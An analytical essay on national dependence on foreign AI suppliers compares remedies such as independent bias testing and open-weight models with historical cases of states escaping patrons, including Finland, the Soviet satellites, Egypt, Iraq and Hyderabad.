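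This is a forecast, and governments have long depended on foreign office software without losing control of policy. Alicia García-Herrero and Soumitra Dutta argue in *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026) that AI is different, because a state could switch its trade contracts to another currency far more easily than it could rebuild the AI systems behind its courts and hospitals. They are right about the whole stack of chips, cloud and data, but less so about models alone, because a ministry that keeps its records in open formats may be able to replace a model quickly. The forecast would look stronger if switching took more time and money with each new contract.

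### What each remedy leaves

| Remedy | What it reduces | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Hidden bias and unnoticed updates | The supplier still controls the model and the data |
| Open-weight model on the government's own machines | Forced updates, foreign access to prompts, sudden loss of service | Values from training, new versions, foreign chips |
| Several suppliers | The power of any one company | Shared biases, and often the same foreign government |
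| Domestic model | Foreign control of training and rules | Foreign chips, and often weaker performance |

Tests of a model work best when they use the ministry's own tasks. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave nine models the official booklets for Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. Models that looked progressive on abstract questionnaires were more centrist on actual policies, so a general political test could mislead a ministry.

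The design of a test also affects how many applications it needs. Suppose a model approves 50 percent of applications from one region and 51 percent of equally good ones from another. A tester using separate applications from each region would need about 78,000 in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The tester could instead submit each application twice, changing only the region. If the result changed in 3 percent of pairs, twice as often in one direction as in the other, about 2,400 pairs would be enough. The ministry would have to repeat the test after every update to the model.

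Running an open-weight model locally removes more of the supplier's power. In early 2025 DeepSeek's online service answered some sensitive questions with only the error message "Content Exists Risk", according to *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). A downloaded copy does not include any such filter on the company's servers, but it keeps restrictions learned in training. Users can change those restrictions by retraining the model, as the American company Perplexity did in 2025 to make a DeepSeek model answer questions that the original avoided. Such retraining takes skill and introduces the retrainer's own judgements. Chatham House considers foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than closed ones, but still a possible source of dependence.

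Using several suppliers helps a ministry notice when one model gives an unusual answer. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that they are neutral, because Martorell and colleagues found that American and Chinese models lean the same way. Two American suppliers are also subject to the same laws.

Japan is trying domestic models. Officials at several ministries compare unlabelled answers from three Japanese models with those from Claude and Nova, which is a good way to judge usefulness without national loyalty affecting the result. But a domestic model could also favour the government that paid for it, a risk that the findings on press freedom suggest is greatest where the state controls the media. Sweden has concentrated on where the system runs. In July 2026 its Government Offices chose a platform that, according to its seller Intric (2026), runs on Swedish infrastructure without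 foreign cloud services. Running a model locally does more to protect data than to prevent bias, because it doesn't change what the model learned in training.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that almost no country can achieve complete independence in AI. The report comes from Brookings and a Brussels institute, which both receive donations from large American technology companies. Dependence on foreign chips supports their argument. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 processors from Nvidia, an American company. García-Herrero and Dutta therefore recommend shared computing for emergencies, as Finland's foreign minister did. Countries would still depend on foreign technology, but they would be able to refuse a supplier's first offer.

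## How dependent states regained full sovereignty

Finland, the Soviet satellites, Egypt and Iraq all eventually became independent of their patrons, but only Iraq managed it mainly by its own efforts. The others did so after their patrons had weakened or lost interest in paying for control. The Indian princely states also outlasted their patron, but India absorbed them within about two years.

### Finland's exit, 1989–1992

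To regain full sovereignty, Finland started with the references to Germany in two treaties. The 1947 peace treaty barred it from buying German weapons, and the 1948 treaty with the Soviet Union named Germany as a possible attacker. By the 1980s the ban was a practical problem, because nearly all the helicopters, aircraft and weapons systems that Finland wanted contained West German parts (Uutela 2017, *Operaatio Pax*). In November 1989 the Defence Ministry proposed changing the peace treaty's military articles, a plan which a Foreign Ministry official named Pax.

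German reunification gave Finland an opportunity to regain full sovereignty. On 12 September 1990 the wartime Allies signed a treaty that restored Germany's sovereignty, and Finnish officials did not want Finland to be the last country in Europe under limits set in the 1940s. They had also asked their embassies about Eastern Europe's treaties with Moscow. According to Kansikas's *Dismantling the Soviet Security System* (2019), all the satellites except Poland had dropped the reference to West Germany when they renewed their treaties in the 1960s and 1970s. Finland, which hated being compared with the satellites, still had that reference in its own treaty.

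On 21 September the Finnish government declared that the peace treaty's references to Germany and its limits on Finland's armed forces were no longer valid. President Mauno Koivisto added that the references to Germany in the 1948 treaty were outdated. The Foreign Ministry had told Moscow and London four days earlier but asked neither for permission. Koivisto had already informed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, through the KGB's representative in Helsinki, without telling the Foreign Ministry. Finland 100 records no opposition from either capital. Kansikas found that Gorbachev's office didn't mind, but that Soviet diplomats complained for weeks about how Finland had acted and sent a formal note in November asking for security guarantees.

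Most Finnish leaders still wanted to keep the rest of the 1948 treaty. They changed their minds after hardline communists failed to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991. Koivisto proposed a replacement the next month, and the two sides planned to sign it on 18 December. Shortly before the ceremony, Russian President Boris Yeltsin forbade the Soviet foreign minister to sign. The Soviet Union then ceased to exist. Finland ended the 1948 treaty on 20 January 1992, when it signed a new treaty with Russia. A week later Koivisto closed the KGB channel.

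Kansikas attributes Finland's exit to weakening Soviet power rather than Finnish resolve. Ritvanen (2021), in *Mureneva kulmakivi* ("The Crumbling Cornerstone"), gives more credit to Koivisto and his officials, who reacted quickly when they had an opening. Both can be right, because the Finns chose their moment well but waited until Moscow was unlikely to stop them.

Finland applied to join the European Community in March 1992 and entered the European Union in 1995. It stayed out of NATO for another 28 years, this time by choice. It applied on 17 May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and joined on 4 April 2023 (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, *Finland's membership in NATO*). President Sauli Niinistö said that day that membership strengthened Finland's "room for manoeuvre" (*Speech by President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö*, 2023). Membership also made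 Finland rely more on American protection, but a country can leave NATO with a year's notice.

### Eastern Europe in 1989

A change in Soviet policy set 1989 apart from earlier crises in the satellite states. Popular opposition was no deeper than before, as Kramer argues in *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc*.

Historians disagree about when Gorbachev gave up the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which Moscow claimed the right to defend communist rule in allied countries. Savranskaya, in *The Logic of 1989*, dates the change to his first months in power. She relies partly on his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, who recalled that Gorbachev told the allied leaders in March 1985 that he would not interfere even if they asked. Kramer replies that Chernyaev did not work for Gorbachev until 1986, and that transcripts declassified in 2010 contradict his account. Kramer dates the decision to the spring of 1989, when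 the Soviet leadership secretly ruled out military intervention under any circumstances. He has the better evidence for what Gorbachev told his allies in 1985. But Savranskaya also cites notes of a Soviet leadership meeting in July 1986, at which Gorbachev said that the methods used in Hungary and Czechoslovakia would no longer work. Gorbachev may have doubted the use of force well before he was ready to let communist governments fall.

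Money was one reason for the change. In March 1988 the Soviet prime minister told his colleagues that the world oil price had fallen from 180 to 54 rubles a ton. Gorbachev said foreign assistance was taking 41 billion rubles a year from the budget, and that the Soviet Union had to look after its own people first. Savranskaya gives at least as much weight to his beliefs. He no longer expected a Western attack, so he needed a buffer less, and he wanted the Soviet Union to join the European economy, which it could hardly do after another invasion. He could still have used force, since several hundred thousand Soviet troops remained in Eastern Europe in 1990.

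The Soviet leadership kept its decision from the satellites because it feared demoralising their rulers. In January 1989 Gorbachev told colleagues that East Europeans wondered how tightly Moscow would hold the leash, and did not know that "if they pull this leash harder, it will break". Polish leaders had already tested Moscow's control in September 1988, when they decided to negotiate with the opposition and told Gorbachev only afterwards. He advised them to go slowly but did not object.

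Poland's Round Table talks ran from February to April 1989 and produced a partly free election in June. The communists and their allies reserved 65 percent of the seats in the lower house for themselves. Solidarity, the trade union the government had banned under martial law, won all the others and 99 of the 100 seats in the new senate. In August, Solidarity adviser Tadeusz Mazowiecki became the bloc's first non-communist prime minister in four decades. The Soviet foreign minister admitted in October that Moscow was concerned but said it respected the will of the Polish people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Warsaw Pact Writes End to Brezhnev Doctrine*.

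Each success made the next attempt less frightening. Hungary's communists negotiated their own free elections and opened the border with Austria, which let East Germans escape to the West. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and East German leaders, who knew Soviet troops would not help them, decided not to shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. By the end of the year communist leaders had also fallen in Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and in Romania, where more than a thousand people died.

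Soviet troops took longer to leave, withdrawing from Hungary and Czechoslovakia in June 1991, Poland in 1993 and eastern Germany in 1994, after West Germany had agreed to contribute 12 billion marks to the cost. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had at first wanted to turn it into a political organisation, but decided to leave after Soviet forces killed civilians in Lithuania that January. East Germans voted for parties that favoured unification, and their country joined West Germany in October 1990.

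### Egypt and Iraq

Egypt became legally independent 34 years before the last British troops left. A nationwide revolt in 1919 convinced British officials that their protectorate could not last. On 28 February 1922 Prime Minister David Lloyd George told Parliament that the protectorate was over. But he also listed four matters that remained "absolutely reserved" to the British government, as recorded in Hansard (1922):

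- the security of British imperial communications, above all the Suez Canal
- Egypt's defence against foreign attack or interference
- the protection of foreign interests and minorities in Egypt
- the Sudan

Lloyd George made this declaration without Egypt's agreement because, he said, no Egyptian government could have committed its country to such terms. He also warned other powers that Britain would treat any interference in Egypt as an unfriendly act. Egypt could therefore have its own king, parliament and constitution, but it could not seek another patron.

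A treaty in 1936 replaced the declaration with an alliance, formally between equals. Britain agreed to keep no more than 10,000 soldiers in Egypt in peacetime, near the canal, and Egypt joined the League of Nations the next year. But in February 1942, with German forces advancing in Libya, Britain wanted King Farouk to appoint the nationalist leader Mustafa al-Nahhas as prime minister, because it thought al-Nahhas's popular party would keep the country quiet. When Farouk resisted, the British ambassador surrounded the palace with tanks on the evening of 4 February and brought him a letter of abdication to sign. Farouk then agreed to appoint al-Nahhas. Nine days later The Spectator's *Egypt's New Government* (1942) praised "the wise decision of King Farouk".

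Nahhas, who had signed the 1936 treaty, cancelled it in October 1951, when he was prime minister again. Britain refused to leave. Egyptians attacked its bases and many workers walked out, and in January 1952 British troops killed about fifty policemen in the city of Ismailia. Army officers overthrew Farouk that July, and the British force near the canal "made no move to interfere", according to History Today's *The Abdication of King Farouk*. By then Britain was short of money, its huge base was costly to defend, and the United States wanted a settlement. Britain agreed in 1954 to withdraw, and its last troops left in June 1956. British troops returned within five months, when Britain and France attacked Egypt after it nationalised the canal company. The United States refused to support the falling pound until the troops withdrew, and they were gone by Christmas.

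Britain governed Iraq under a League of Nations mandate, which obliged it to prepare the country for independence and report on its progress. Iraq joined the League as an independent state in October 1932, but it had already signed a treaty that gave Britain two air bases for 25 years and required the two governments to consult on foreign policy. When army officers brought an anti-British government to power in April 1941, Britain invaded, defeated the Iraqi army within a month and kept troops in the country until 1947.

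In July 1958, Iraq's pro-British government ordered troops to Jordan by a route that passed near Baghdad. Their officers instead seized the city and overthrew the monarchy, and soldiers killed the king. Britain sent paratroopers to Jordan and the United States landed marines in Lebanon, but neither tried to reverse the coup. The last British airmen left Iraq in 1959. Foreign companies kept control of most of Iraq's oil production until 1972, forty years after independence.

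### The princely states, 1947–1949

When Britain left India in August 1947, its supremacy over the princely states lapsed, and their rulers became legally free to choose their own future. In practice, the last viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, pressed them to join India or Pakistan. At first he asked them to hand over only defence, foreign affairs and communications. Britain had already controlled all three, so a prince could believe he was exchanging one patron for another. Nearly all the rulers whose states lay within India's new borders had signed agreements to join it by 15 August.

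India then asked the princely states to give up their remaining powers. By the end of 1949 it had merged most of them into larger units and taken over their governments, in return for pensions to their rulers that it abolished in 1971. The Nizam of Hyderabad held out for independence, but in September 1948 the Indian army invaded and defeated his forces in five days, while the United Nations Security Council was still considering his complaint.

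The Nizam of Hyderabad had several weaknesses that Finland did not. Indian territory surrounded his state, most of his subjects were Hindus with little say in his Muslim-led government, and no foreign power was ready to defend him. Britain had also kept the princes out of international politics for more than a century, so other countries had never recognised Hyderabad as a state. By contrast, independence in 1922 gave Egypt a recognised place among states, which made it much harder to absorb, even though Britain kept substantial powers there.

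### What made exit possible

In several countries, similar acts of defiance failed at one time and succeeded at another.

| Country | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1958: a coalition that Moscow disliked fell under Soviet pressure. | 1990: Finland reinterpreted its treaties, and Soviet diplomats only complained. |
| Hungary | 1956: Soviet troops crushed a government that had promised free elections. | 1990: Hungary held free elections with Soviet troops still in the country. |
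| Egypt | 1942: British tanks forced the king to accept Britain's choice of prime minister. | 1952: army officers removed the king, and British troops stayed in their bases. |
| Iraq | 1941: Britain invaded after an anti-British coup. | 1958: Britain let an anti-British coup stand. |

The main change between these dates was in what the patrons were able or willing to do, while the clients gained little strength relative to them. The comparison is imperfect because resistance can itself change a patron's mind. Attacks on the canal bases made Britain more willing to leave, and the memory of Solidarity made another crackdown in Poland look pointless.

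There were four exits from dependence, counting the Soviet satellites as one because a single Soviet decision freed them all. The client's own effort was the main cause only in Iraq, where officers carried out the 1958 coup without outside help. Egypt comes closest to being a second example, since its people made the occupation expensive, but Britain's poverty and American pressure did as much to end it. Finland and the satellites needed a change in Moscow first. Japan got better terms from the United States in 1960 but stayed in the alliance, so it doesn't count as an exit.

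Rival powers helped mostly by restraining the old patron or offering the dependent state another bloc to join. The United States restrained Britain in Egypt in 1956, and the European Community offered membership to Finland and Eastern Europe. International bodies were less useful. The League of Nations hastened Iraq's legal independence but left the British bases in place, and the United Nations did nothing for Hyderabad. Domestic institutions seldom forced a patron out, but they determined what a country could do once it had the chance to leave. Finland had an army, a parliament and experienced diplomats, so it could replace its treaty with the Soviet Union within months.

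### Waiting for an AI patron to decline

Countries that depend on foreign AI today still have most of these ways out, but they would lose nearly all of them if one power gained a decisive lead in AI.

| What helped past clients | AI dependence today | A decisive AI lead |
|---|---|---|
| The patron's decline | Possible, as with earlier technological leads | Unlikely while the lead keeps growing |
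| The patron's change of mind | Possible | Possible, but the patron would have fewer reasons |
| A rival patron | China, and open-weight models from several countries | None strong enough to help |
| International bodies | Weak | Effective only if the leader chose to obey them |
| Domestic institutions | Within each government's control | Dependent on the leader's tolerance |
| Revolt or refusal | Customers can stop buying | Very unlikely to succeed |

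The patron's decline matters most, because it gave clients a reason to wait. Britain came out of the Second World War deeply in debt to a stronger ally, and the Soviet Union could not afford both its army and its allies. Both patrons also needed large numbers of soldiers and officials to keep control. A state with a decisive AI lead would have no equal competitor to exhaust it, and it could use machines for much of its surveillance, administration and fighting.

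The leaders of an AI hegemon could still change their minds. Gorbachev is the most hopeful precedent, since he had the troops to intervene and chose not to. But falling oil revenue and the wish to join a richer Western economy influenced him, and an AI hegemon might face neither pressure. He also came to power because his predecessor had died. Such a change would be less likely if rulers used AI to keep opponents out of power or to build their policies into systems that their successors could not change.

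Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year a patron has a 1.5 percent chance of becoming too weak to keep control and a 0.5 percent chance of changing its mind. A client would then have an even chance of getting free within about 34 years, which is how long Egypt waited. If a decisive lead removed the patron's chance of decline but not its chance of changing its mind, that period would grow to about 138 years.

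The lead in AI might not last. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended after four years, partly because of Soviet spies. If AI spreads as quickly, dependent countries could again wait for a rival to appear, unless the leading power has disarmed everyone else by then.
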